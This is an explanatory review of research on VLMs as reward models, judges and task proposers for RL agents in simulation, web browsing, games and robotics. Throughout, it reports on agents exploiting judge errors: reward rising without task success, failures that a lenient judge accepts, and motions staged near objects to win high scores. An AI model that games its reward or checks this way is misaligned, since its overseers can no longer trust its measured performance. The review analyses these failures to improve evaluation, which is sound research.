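Agents can exploit newer generative VLMs as well as CLIP. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that had to assemble a nut, and its only reward was the yes-or-no output of a generative VLM that had not been trained on the task. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. In a sample recording, the VLM reported success before the nut was in place.

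The agent found the false positives first and never truly succeeded at the task, as the cup example would suggest for a task that an untrained agent almost never completes by chance. This differs from the failure Baumli and colleagues had looked for in 2023, in which true reward falls late in training.

Models built for robots make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. Rephrasing the instruction can also change a model's score for the same robot recording, which is what the title of *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) refers to.

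These cases show that agents exploit VLM rewards, but not how often. Measuring that requires recording the true outcome alongside the VLM reward throughout training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which language models learn to answer questions about images. It tracks the gap between the reward and a correct check across models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

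### Asking which of two images is better

A VLM that can't reliably decide whether a cup is on a shelf may still manage to decide which of two pictures comes closer. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built a reward from such comparisons:

1. The agent practises, and a program stores the camera images.
2. The program picks two images at random and asks a VLM to describe how well each achieves the goal. It then sends the description back and asks for a verdict: the first image, the second, or no preference.
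3. A small network learns to give each image a score, so that preferred images score higher. The program discards pairs without a preference.
4. The agent trains on these scores, and the cycle starts again with new images.

The network turns two scores into a probability that the VLM prefers image 1 over image 0:

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{r(s_1)}}{e^{r(s_0)} + e^{r(s_1)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the VLM prefers image 1 is 0.73. Training widens the gap between the scores a little when the VLM prefers image 1 and narrows it otherwise, so a few wrong judgments among many right ones do limited damage.

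The cycle also gives some protection against systematic errors. Because the pairs come from the agent's own practice, a new trick enters the comparisons soon after the agent starts using it. In the cup example, the VLM would compare an image of the cup held in front of the shelf with one of a cup standing on it. The trick loses its advantage if the VLM picks the right image, but survives if the VLM can't tell them apart or if the agent has never shelved a cup, so there is no better image to compare.

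Wang and colleagues tested seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, with five training runs each. On every task, their agents beat agents trained on CLIP's similarity and agents trained on scores between 0 and 1 that the same VLM gave directly. On the drawer task, the VLM's direct scores were mostly 0, so the network apparently learned to predict 0 whatever the robot did. The VLM's comparisons worked about as well as ones computed from the true reward on every task except folding the cloth, and better on sweeping a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect the sweeping result comes from a fault in the benchmark's reward, which also gives credit for grasping the cube.

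The learned reward was still noisy. It should rise steadily during an expert's successful attempt, but it had many dips where a learning agent could get stuck. For the three tabletop tasks, the researchers also made the robot transparent in the images so that the VLM's output would depend more on the object. This rules out any exploit in which the arm blocks the view, but images from a real camera would need extra editing to achieve the same effect.

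### GoalLadder: a ranking of goal images

In *RL-VLM-F*, a wrong verdict stays in the training data. GoalLadder, from Zakharov and Whiteson, gives the VLM a chance to correct itself. It keeps up to ten images that the agent has already reached and that may show the goal. A new image joins only if the VLM prefers it to the current leader. The VLM then compares pairs from the list repeatedly, and each result changes the image's rating *e*:

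$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_j - e_i)/C}}, \qquad e_i \leftarrow e_i + T\,(S_i - E_i)$$

*E* is the expected result for image *i* against image *j*, *S* is the actual result, and *C* and *T* are constants. With the values common in chess, *C* = 400 and *T* = 32, a win between equally rated images adds 16 points to the winner's rating. A win over an image rated 200 points lower adds only about 8, because that win was more likely. An image that leads because of one lucky verdict will probably lose later comparisons and drop back.

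A separate network compresses the agent's current image and the leading image into short vectors, and the agent's reward is the negative distance between them. The VLM never scores the agent's behaviour directly, so the agent can exploit a VLM error only if the wrongly preferred image reaches the top of the ranking and stays there. This can happen when the error is systematic. If the VLM always prefers an image of the cup held in front of the shelf, repeated judgments only confirm that image's lead. The distance can also be misleading because similar-looking images may show different stages of a task, which the researchers list as a limitation.

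With the robot visible in the images, GoalLadder averaged a success rate of about 95% across two classic control problems and five robot tasks, against about 45% for RL-VLM-F. The gap is partly due to the small number of questions each method could ask the VLM. The limit was the same for both, but it favors GoalLadder, which needs the VLM only to find a good image, not to train a reward network. GoalLadder needed about 4,500 questions on average on the robot tasks. Chen and colleagues later ran RL-VLM-F with the same VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and report that it succeeded every time at opening a drawer and sweeping a cube into a hole, two tasks it had struggled with in the GoalLadder comparison. Each GoalLadder result also comes from only three training runs.

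### VLM-AR3L: rewarding progress between images

RL-VLM-F and GoalLadder both assume that states can be ordered from far from the goal to near it. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple task where no such order exists, in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Each position is ahead of the one before, but after a full circle the agent is back at the start, so no set of fixed scores can rise at every step. Agents learned the task when trained on comparisons between earlier and later images, but failed when trained on scores for single images.

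VLM-AR3L uses both kinds of reward in equal parts. One network scores the current image, as in RL-VLM-F. Another takes the current image and the one from 16 steps earlier, and estimates the probability that the VLM would prefer whichever image comes first. The program runs this network with the images in each order. The reward from this comparison is 1 if the probability is above 0.52 with the current image first and below 0.48 with the earlier image first, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise.

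Suppose the network gives the current image 0.70 when it comes first and, after the swap, gives the earlier image 0.40. Both answers favour the current image, so the reward is 1. If the second answer is 0.60, the network favours whichever image comes first, and the agent gets no reward. Without this check, performance dropped markedly. Order can have a large effect on a VLM's answers. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports that one small model preferred the second image in more than 80% of comparisons on each of four tasks, although the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

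On six simpler tasks, VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both succeeded every time. In Minecraft they differed:

| Task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Milk a cow | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

These are averages over three training runs, and RL-VLM-F's results varied so much between runs that the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also come from the best version of each policy saved during training. This makes a flawed reward look better than it is, because a policy that succeeds for a while and then starts exploiting the reward still counts as a success.

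The paper's own figures for CLIP suggest how much this can matter. Chen and colleagues showed several models 100 pairs of images per task and asked which image was closer to the goal. Gemini was right in 70% to 91% of cases, depending on the task. For opening a drawer, CLIP was right in 7% of cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so an agent that maximised CLIP's score should have kept the drawer shut. Yet agents trained on that score have a success rate of 0.33 on this task, which probably means that one run in three opened the drawer at some point.

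Comparing images over time also allows a different exploit. If an agent can keep earning reward by going round a ring, it can in principle also earn reward from a useless loop in which every stretch looks like progress. The −1 for moving backwards helps only if the network classifies the return stretch as backward movement.

### Shaping: a guarantee that needs a task reward

There is a way to rule out such loops. Potential-based shaping gives every state a potential Φ, a guess at how close it is to the goal, and pays the agent the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one:

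$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The program adds *F* to the task reward *R*. If γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0.2 to one with 0.5, then back, it first gains 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 and then loses 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.32, so it loses more than it gains over the loop. It also loses 0.05 per step by standing still at 0.5. If it received the potential itself as a reward, it would gain 0.5 per step by standing there.

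Over a whole episode of *T* steps, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the best policy for *R* stays the best however wrong Φ is. A bad potential can slow learning, but it cannot give an exploit a higher return than the task.

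Müller and Kudenko learn Φ from a VLM's comparisons, much as *RL-VLM-F* learns its reward. Because errors matter less here, they use small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, that fit on a single graphics card. On seven simulated robot tasks, the models' comparisons were correct 48% to 75% of the time; always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. Shaping still sped up learning compared with the success reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where the comparisons were no better than chance.

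The researchers also added RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the reward for success. This helped on some tasks but interfered with learning on three others. On one of the three, turning on a stove burner, the VLM's labels were correct 70% of the time, so fairly good labels did not prevent the problem when the agent could collect the learned reward directly.

In a further test, a program designed to give wrong verdicts replaced the VLM. Even when every verdict was wrong, agents learned to open a door, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, they ended up doing better than agents without shaping, perhaps because a misleading potential still makes the agent try more things. Some of the benefit of shaping, like some of LAMP's benefit with lines from *Hamlet*, may therefore have little to do with what the VLM knows about the task.

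The guarantee is always relative to *R*, and in pre-training there is no *R*. With *R* at zero, every policy earns −Φ(*s*₀), and they all tie. Shaping preserves the best policies in this case too, but only because all policies are equally good, so the agent has nothing to learn. There are two obvious ways round this, and both lose the protection:

- If the final potential is not set to zero, the agent earns more for ending in a state that the VLM rates highly, including one it rates highly by mistake. The reward for improvement that Fan and colleagues used for the Nether portal works this way, with no discounting.
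- If the VLM's own reward takes the place of *R*, shaping preserves the best policies for that reward, and these may be exploits.

Shaping fits better after pre-training, once someone has supplied the correct reward that LAMP's argument also relies on.

### The goals still come from people

All of these repairs address the reward gap. BiMI, the comparisons, the ranking and the check on order make false positives rarer or reduce the reward an agent gets from them, and shaping limits their effect when a true reward exists. None of them addresses the goal gap, because the researchers supplied the task in every experiment. For example, GoalLadder's "goal discovery" finds an image of an open drawer after a person has asked for one.

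Several repairs also become harder to use when a model proposes the goals. Huang and colleagues wrote 97 instructions by hand for Montezuma's Revenge, and setting BiMI's threshold requires examples of correct behaviour. Shaping requires a success check for every task. The comparison methods need only a sentence describing the goal, but they were tested with one goal at a time. GoalLadder asked the VLM 4,500 questions per robot task. At that rate, LiFT's 40 proposed goals would require 180,000 questions, unless the VLM's judgements could be reused across goals.

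A flawed reward could also distort the choice of goals. OMNI favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing quickly. If a VLM rather than program code measured that rate, an agent that had just discovered how to fool the VLM on one task would appear to be learning fast, and OMNI would choose that task more often.

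## 2024–2025: Agents for the web and for games that set their own tasks

LiFT's agent learned nothing from model-chosen goals and rewards unless it started from a policy that imitated human players. From 2024, some researchers started with a much more capable agent, a generative VLM that could already use a website or play a game to some extent. Other VLMs proposed its tasks and judged its attempts. These researchers were using the method to continue training an agent with broad skills rather than to pre-train one from nothing.

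The judge's mistakes do less harm when the agent has a head start. In the cup example, the arm succeeded in only 2% of episodes, so only 27% of the rewards went to real successes. If it had succeeded in 15% of episodes, 76% of the rewards would have gone to real successes. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), which applies the approach to robots, explicitly assumes that the robot has this head start and can already do its tasks some of the time, so that practice refines its behaviour.

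### Tasks from the name of a website

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, trained agents to use websites. The agent sees a screenshot in which each link and text box has a number, and it replies with a number and an action, such as clicking or typing. It has ten steps to complete a task. The paper treats the tasks that real users would ask for, and whether the agent satisfied them, as hidden during training. Two VLMs stand in for them, much as *J* stands in for *J\**. One round of training goes as follows:

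1. Claude 3 Sonnet, a VLM from Anthropic, receives the name of a website, an example task and a list of rules, and writes 25 tasks. The researchers generated 100,000 tasks in this way for one set of public websites, before training began.
2. The agent attempts a random sample of the tasks.
3. A judge, by default also Claude 3 Sonnet, reads the task, the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
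4. The agent learns to imitate its own successful attempts, including the reasoning it wrote before each action.

The last step maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} \hat R(\tau, g) \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

where *R̂* is the judge's verdict on attempt τ at task *g*, and π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *g*) is the probability that the agent takes action *aₜ* when it sees screen *sₜ*. Failed attempts have a weight of 0 and drop out. A false positive makes the agent more likely to repeat a failure. Unlike the human demonstrations that Flamingo filtered, the next round's attempts come from the updated agent, so a mistake can grow from round to round.

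The rules in the proposer's prompt affect which goals the agent practises. For the public websites, the proposer must suggest tasks that a likely user would want done. Each task must take a minimum of three to seven steps, need no sign-in, not depend on the user's location or the current time, and leave a result that the judge can check from three screenshots and an answer. These rules help narrow the reward gap by making tasks easier to judge, but they widen the goal gap by excluding much of what people do online, such as replying to a message or finding a nearby restaurant that is still open. For two other sites, a forum and a shop, the prompt explicitly allows tasks that real users wouldn't do.

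Claude also proposed impossible tasks when it was given only a website's name. For OpenStreetMap, it suggested finding the nearest cinema and its showtimes, but the site doesn't list showtimes. When the researchers added screenshots from their own visits to the site, success on the map tests rose from 19.5% to 21.7%. The screenshots made little difference on the forum and the shop, where the tests were simpler.

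### What the web agents gained

The agents were versions of LLaVA, an open-source VLM, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. They initially failed almost every task, so the researchers trained them to imitate 11,220 attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet on 85 websites. Claude judged only a quarter of its own attempts successful. For the second benchmark, the researchers added 9,000 attempts by Claude on the test sites themselves. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as free of human supervision, which is fair for the practice itself, but the agents had first learned by imitating a stronger model.

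The table compares success rates after the warm-up with those after practice.

| Test | Judge | After warm-up | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, 7B agent | Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| WebVoyager, 34B agent | Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| WebArena Easy, 7B agent | Programs | 18.0% | 24.6% |

Claude 3 Sonnet scored 42.4% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 13 public websites. It also judged the agents' attempts during training, so the agents in the first two rows could in principle have learned to exploit its mistakes as a judge. To check, Zhou and colleagues had five PhD students judge 200 attempts by each agent. The students disagreed with Claude on 8.6% of individual attempts, but their success rates differed from Claude's by only 1.7% on average.

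The second figure is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 16 of the successes and 5 of the failures. The judge's count of 21 successes is almost right, although it misjudged nine attempts. The count is accurate enough to compare agents, but about a quarter of the attempts the agent would learn to imitate are failures.

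Two further results make it unlikely that the agents were mainly fooling Claude. An agent trained with a different proposer and judge, the small open-source model Qwen2VL-7B, reached 21.7% when Claude scored the test. Making up a plausible answer is the obvious way to fool a judge that sees only three screenshots, but people who classified the 7B agent's errors found that made-up answers fell from 37% to 23%.

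WebArena Easy gives the clearest evidence on tasks written by people, because programs check the results. (The paper also calls WebVoyager's tasks human-annotated, but a language model probably helped to write them, since the paper says it followed WebVoyager's procedure to generate synthetic tasks.) Of the 208 tasks, 108 are original WebArena tasks for OpenStreetMap. The researchers rewrote the other 100, for the forum and the shop, because the originals were too hard. The programs had also given false positives on those originals, where about half of the warmed-up agent's successes were guesses of "no" or "N/A" that happened to match the expected answer.

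The practice improved success on requests that people wrote. The biggest gain, from 25.4% to 42.3%, was on the simplified shop tasks, which include browsing the "Patio and Garden" category. The gain on the original map tasks, which had not been simplified, was small, from 15.2% to 19.5%, or about five more tasks out of 108. For the map, the proposer's prompt had also contained three hand-written examples of suitable tasks.

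Zhou and colleagues also tested the agents on 85 websites where they had never practised, using 500 tasks that Claude wrote. The 7B agent's success rate rose from 9.1% to 16.3%. The paper cites the same appendix for these websites and for the 85 used in the warm-up, so the agent had probably already seen Claude use these sites.

### Why judging can be easier than doing

The paper attributes its results to VLMs being better at proposing and judging web tasks than at carrying them out. Putting a particular product in a basket takes several correct clicks, but one look at the basket shows whether it is there. Qwen2VL-7B could complete only 7.5% of the WebArena Easy tasks, but as proposer and judge it helped the 7B agent improve from 18.0% to 23.1%. This result is good evidence for the explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of limitations, which says that open-source VLMs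 were too unreliable to serve as judges.

The advantage depended on having Claude judge the outcome of each task. When Claude judged every step instead, it approved too many, and an agent that imitated the approved steps ended up worse than before it practised. When Claude wrote a program to check each task, it often made up a web address that the agent was supposed to reach, so most tasks became impossible to pass. The agent trained with these programs also did worse than one trained on verdicts about the outcome.

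Unlike Huang and colleagues' agents, the web agents had no true reward to learn from when the judge missed a success, but they had their earlier skills. If the judge misses most successes, an agent that learns by imitation simply has few new examples to copy.

### What people supplied to SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses one Gemini model to set tasks, another to play and another to score the result. The player sees the screen of a 3D game and controls a keyboard and mouse. It began as Gemini Flash-Lite, which completed only 3.2% of the team's test tasks before any training on games. The larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

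People contributed a great deal before self-improvement began:

- **Demonstrations.** Participants played the training games while the team recorded the screen and their key presses. Some described their actions afterwards, and others followed live instructions from a second person. These recordings make up most of the training data.
- **Tasks for reinforcement learning.** Participants started from random points in the games and suggested things to do from there. The team added tasks found in the recorded play and removed those that a person couldn't finish in time. Programs, not Gemini, checked whether the agent had succeeded.
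- **Ratings.** People marked recorded attempts as successes or failures, and compared pairs of attempts at the same task. The team used these judgements to evaluate agents and to calibrate reward models.

Gemini Pro also added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of recordings. After this training, the agent could carry out many instructions in games it had never seen, including ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village.

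The paper's abstract says that SIMA 2 can then learn new skills "from scratch" in a new environment. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says more accurately that after learning from human demonstrations, the agent can learn in new games without *additional* human data. Before it started on ASKA, the agent had already learned from people about walking, menus, tools and fighting.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

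During self-improvement, the task setter gives the agent an instruction that looks achievable from the current state of the game, such as gathering berries when the agent is standing beside a bush. The task setter can change the task as the situation changes, whereas LiFT and PAE fixed their tasks before training. Researchers can steer it by rewriting its prompt or by giving it the agent's evaluation results, so that it sets more tasks the agent is bad at. It can also favour tasks the agent is likely to make progress on, an idea taken from *OMNI*.

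A separate Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so without unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. This setup is a much more capable version of Baumli and colleagues' idea of using a VLM as the reward for any task that can be put into words.

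The team used a small set of recordings to write the rubric so that its scores would agree with human preferences between pairs of attempts. The paper reports neither the size of the set nor how often the scores agreed. Preferences also can't determine which score should separate failure from success. If people prefer attempt A to attempt B but both failed, scores of 40 and 20 fit that preference, but so do scores of 80 and 60, which the threshold of 50 would count as successes. The team had collected yes-or-no ratings that could have tested this threshold, but the paper doesn't report how well the ratings matched it.

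If the task setter relies on these scores, errors in them can distort its choice of tasks, as they could with OMNI. Here, the agent may stop practising a skill too early. For example, if the reward model counts opening the crafting menu as making an axe, the score for crafting rises, the task setter turns to skills with lower scores, and the agent stops practising before it has made an axe. The list of proposed tasks would not reveal the problem, since every task on it might be sensible.

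### Practice in ASKA and in generated worlds

The SIMA Team report three experiments.

| Experiment | What the agent practised | Result | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed tasks | A list supplied by people | Success on less than a quarter of the tasks at first, and on all of them later | The Gemini reward model used in training |
| ASKA, open-ended | Tasks set by Gemini | Built a shelter within an hour, further than earlier agents got | Progress in the game, with people giving the instructions |
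| Genie 3 | Mainly finding things in generated city scenes | Higher scores on nearly all practised tasks, often by 25 points or more | The Gemini reward model used in training |

The fixed tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in a shelter and opening a workshop menu. The agent's average score eventually passed that of people with at least several hours' experience of ASKA. But the rubric deducts points for unnecessary actions, so a person who looked around before picking up the sticks could score lower than an agent that went straight to them. The agent had also practised these tasks many times with the same reward model. Its higher average shows that it did what the rubric rewards, but doesn't establish that it plays ASKA better than experienced people. The paper also shows frames of the trained agent going to a rain collector and putting out a campfire, so at least some of the new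 skills were real.

In the open-ended experiment, the task setter was prompted to focus on skills that matter for progress: gathering, crafting, using menus and building. The agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games, but improved after the task setter repeatedly gave it tasks involving the menu. People then gave the agent step-by-step instructions towards summoning the first villager, and it built a shelter, an intermediate step towards that goal.

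This is the strongest of the three results because it is measured by what the agent achieves in the game, such as building a shelter, so the reward model's mistakes can't inflate it. It also tests whether practice on Gemini's tasks prepared the agent to follow instructions from people. However, the paper reports the result only as a diagram of the stages each agent reached. It doesn't report how many sessions there were or whether the instructors knew which agent they were instructing, which matters because instructors can help an agent a good deal by adapting their instructions. The experiment provides little evidence about whether Gemini would choose worthwhile goals unaided, because the researchers had told it that progress was what mattered.

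Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, generates a world as video, frame by frame, in response to the agent's key presses. The agent practised in city scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural scenes, where one task was to reach a red mushroom. It scored higher than before on most of the tasks in nature, so it had not just memorised the city scenes. But it could still have learned a trick that gets high scores from the judge without completing the task, because such a trick could transfer from a city to a forest as easily as a skill. A generated world has no conventional game code that could detect whether the agent reached the mushroom, so checking these scores would require people or a different model.

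### Judging an agent with the model that trained it

Two of SIMA 2's three results therefore depend on the judge that also supplied the training reward. Let *s* be the agent's true success rate, *a* the share of successes that the judge accepts and *b* the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The measured success rate is

$$v = a\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

Suppose *s* is 20%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 5%, so the measured rate is 22%. After training, the measured rate is 50%. If *a* and *b* haven't changed, the agent's true success rate is now about 53%. But if the agent has learned to fail in ways that the judge accepts, so that *b* has risen to 40%, the true rate could still be 20%. The judge's scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

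Calibrating the judge before training isn't enough, because *b* can change as the agent learns. Someone also has to check attempts by the trained agent, as the five students did for the web agents. The SIMA 2 team had an easier option. It had already tested the original agent on ASKA tasks with programs that read the text on the screen, and could have run the improved agent through the same tests, but the paper reports no such score.

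Because Gemini fills all three roles, the models may also make the same mistake. If Gemini confuses a rain collector with a water barrel, the agent could walk to the barrel when the task specifies the rain collector, and the reward model could still give it 90. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but agreement between three versions of Gemini would be weak evidence that it didn't.

### Practice that made an agent worse

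*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, shows that such practice can go badly. The researchers tried a variation of Proposer-Agent-Evaluator on Game Boy games, using Gemma-4-31B, an open-source VLM from Google. The model looked at the screen, proposed a task, attempted it and judged its own attempt. If it judged the attempt successful, it tried again from a slightly different starting point, and the researchers saved the repeat attempts that it also judged successful. They then trained a model to imitate the saved attempts and gave it control of the buttons.

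The test consisted of 500 human-written tasks, such as unlocking a door or catching a fish, across ten games. Programs checked success by comparing the screen with reference images. Average success fell from 40.7% before practice to 22.6% after it. It fell from 38.8% to 8.2% in *Pokémon Red*, which the agent had practised, and from 36.0% to 4.0% in *Pokémon Crystal*, which it hadn't.

Ashok and colleagues suspect that the agent often judged its failures to be successes. That is plausible, but the errors would have to be frequent. If the agent had succeeded at its own tasks about 40% of the time, more than 90% of the attempts saved by a judge like the one in the cup example would have been real successes. The losses were larger in games the agent hadn't practised, so some of the harm may have come from training on a narrow set of situations, which would happen even with a perfect judge. Training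 on attempts that a program had verified would separate the two explanations. The decline was visible because programs scored the test. If Gemma had scored it instead, a tendency to accept failures could have hidden much of the decline.

An alternative that began with novelty did slightly better. The researchers used a novelty bonus to train agents to reach unfamiliar screens, so the VLM, Gemma, only had to explain what had happened. It figured out from the most novel recordings how each game worked, and could consult its notes during the tests. Average success rose to 41.5%, with a large gain in one *Bomberman* game and large losses in both *Deja Vu* games.

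The same benchmark also gives reason to doubt that a model will set good goals in an unfamiliar game. When the researchers asked leading models how to progress through *Pokémon Red* and *Crystal*, the answers were nearly perfect. For two fan-made Pokémon games, the models got less than 30% right. The difference affected their play. On the first frame of *Pokémon Red*, an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash set itself the goal of triggering the scene with Professor Oak, before anything on the screen had mentioned him. In the fan-made *Pokémon Brown*, where the player has to walk south to the next town to get a first Pokémon, the same agent wandered in and out of houses and never left the starting town.

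## 2024–2026: Robots that practise tasks chosen and scored by models

A game can restart after a failed attempt, but if a robot knocks a mug behind the table, someone has to fetch it. Robots also practise in real time and can break things, so useless goals and mistaken rewards are a bigger problem than in Minecraft. In most systems for real robots, people have still chosen the tasks or stood by to help.

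### Task proposals for a fleet of robots

*AutoRT* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports one of the larger attempts to use models to choose tasks for real robots. A VLM described what was in front of each robot, and a language model proposed varied instructions for it to carry out. The choice of tasks also took into account safety and how much the robot could do without help. More than 20 robots in several buildings recorded 77,000 episodes, acting alone in some and steered by a person with a remote control in others.

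The purpose was to collect training data, and the paper emphasises how diverse the recordings were. Diversity is a sensible aim for a training set, but like novelty it doesn't show that the tasks were useful. The paper also claims that language models can be used to align the robots' data collection with human preferences. That would narrow the goal gap if the preferences in the prompt are those of the people who later use the robots.

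Recordings of a person controlling a robot are useful even if nobody scores them. A robot meant to improve through its own attempts needs those attempts scored, and by 2026 several groups were training VLMs to score them.

### Teaching a judge what failure looks like

Most recorded robot data comes from demonstrations that worked, so a judge trained on it sees very few failures. In *RoboReward*, the researchers manufactured failures from successes. They started with Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million demonstrations by real robots, and used two tricks:

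- **Change the instruction and keep the video.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a success for that instruction. For "clean the pot on the stove", the same video shows a failure.
- **Keep the instruction and cut the video short.** The robot has then made some progress or none, depending on where the cut falls.

GPT-5 mini, a small VLM from OpenAI, described each video and planned the false instructions. A language model then wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejected those that didn't fit their scores. The researchers added episodes from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials in which human evaluators had scored real successes and failures. This gave 45,072 training examples, each with a video, an instruction and a score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means the final scene meets every requirement, 4 means it misses one minor requirement, and 1 means nothing relevant has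 changed.

The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Leaving out the manufactured failures raised the smaller model's average error on the full benchmark from 0.845 points to 1.450. On RoboArena episodes alone the error hardly changed, presumably because RoboArena already contains natural failures.

The benchmark has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with instructions that don't appear in the training data. A person checked every label and threw out those that the video didn't justify. The researchers tested 22 models, some of which are listed here with their average error in points.

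| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, in last place | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall ranking probably overstates how good the top two models are. GPT-5 mini helped to write and filter many of the labels, and the people who checked them saw its explanation next to each one, which may be part of why it beats the larger GPT-5. The RoboReward models learned from labels made in the same way. The RoboArena column is a fairer test because its scores came from human evaluators. Both RoboReward models still do best there, but they had trained on 7,337 other RoboArena episodes. The ordinary Qwen3-VL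 8B also beats GPT-5 mini on this part, so the extra training improved a model that was already fairly good at scoring.

Accuracy varied widely between collections of robot videos. GPT-5, for example, had an average error of 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another. This is a problem for a robot whose tasks come from a model, because the scoring model may be inaccurate on any new kind of task, and nobody will have checked it on that kind.

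Average error also doesn't distinguish leniency from strictness. If one judge gives every near miss a 5 instead of a 4, and another gives every success a 4 instead of a 5, they could have the same average error. But only the lenient judge rewards the robot for holding a toy over the towel instead of putting it down.

### From a better score to a better robot

Before building the benchmark, *RoboReward* tested whether a judge's accuracy matters for training. On three simulated tasks, robots trained with more accurate judges were generally more successful, with a correlation of 0.83. Judges that scored progress worked better than judges that had learned to answer yes or no. Robots trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward.

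The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not seen. The arm started from a policy learned from demonstrations and received one reward at the end of each attempt. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
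| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's scores produced much of the improvement that human scores did, although human scores still gave better results. Two tasks with 20 trials each are too few to measure the gap precisely. Gemini's scores hardly helped on the monkey task. The arm initially succeeded so rarely there that, as in the cup example, even a slightly lenient judge would give most of its rewards to failures. On the drawer task, Gemini's scores helped more than the paper's description of the improvement as "minimal" suggests.

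Gemini scored some attempts too high and others too low. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the failed attempt, it named the objects on the table correctly, but then described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. It apparently filled in the action that the scene suggested. A robot can exploit this kind of mistake by making the expected movements near the right object without completing the task.

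### Three questions for the same model

A judge can answer different questions about the same attempt, and Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, compared three of them. They trained a separate version of Qwen3-VL 8B for each:

- **Comparison.** Which of two images is closer to the goal? The reward is 1 for the later image, −1 for the earlier one, and 0 if the model gives no valid answer.
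- **Progress.** How far along is the task, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1?
- **Completion.** Is the task done, yes or no?

The training videos came from 24 sources, including robots, simulations and people handling objects. The researchers took 11 evenly spaced images from each video and labelled each with the fraction of the video that had elapsed, so an image from halfway through was labelled 0.5. This takes almost no effort because nobody has to score the images, but time is only a proxy for progress. If someone spends the first half of a video looking for a jar's lid, the label reaches 0.5 before they start closing the jar.

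Training reduced the progress model's average error on these labels from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test images are spread as evenly as the training images, this is still worse than always answering 0.5, which would give an average error of about 0.273. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward, because the robot would get the same score whatever it did. A learning robot needs the model to put observations in the right order, and the model did better at this. When comparing which of two observations was further along, it matched the simulator 80.1% of the time on simulated attempts by the robot's starting policy and 93.4% of the time on attempts by the trained policy. This increase is reassuring because training could have led the robot to states that the model misjudged, although the test covered only 80 attempts.

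Wu and colleagues used each model as the reward for reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, starting with a policy that had learned by imitation.

| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |
| Progress | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| Completion | 57.0% ± 2.2 |
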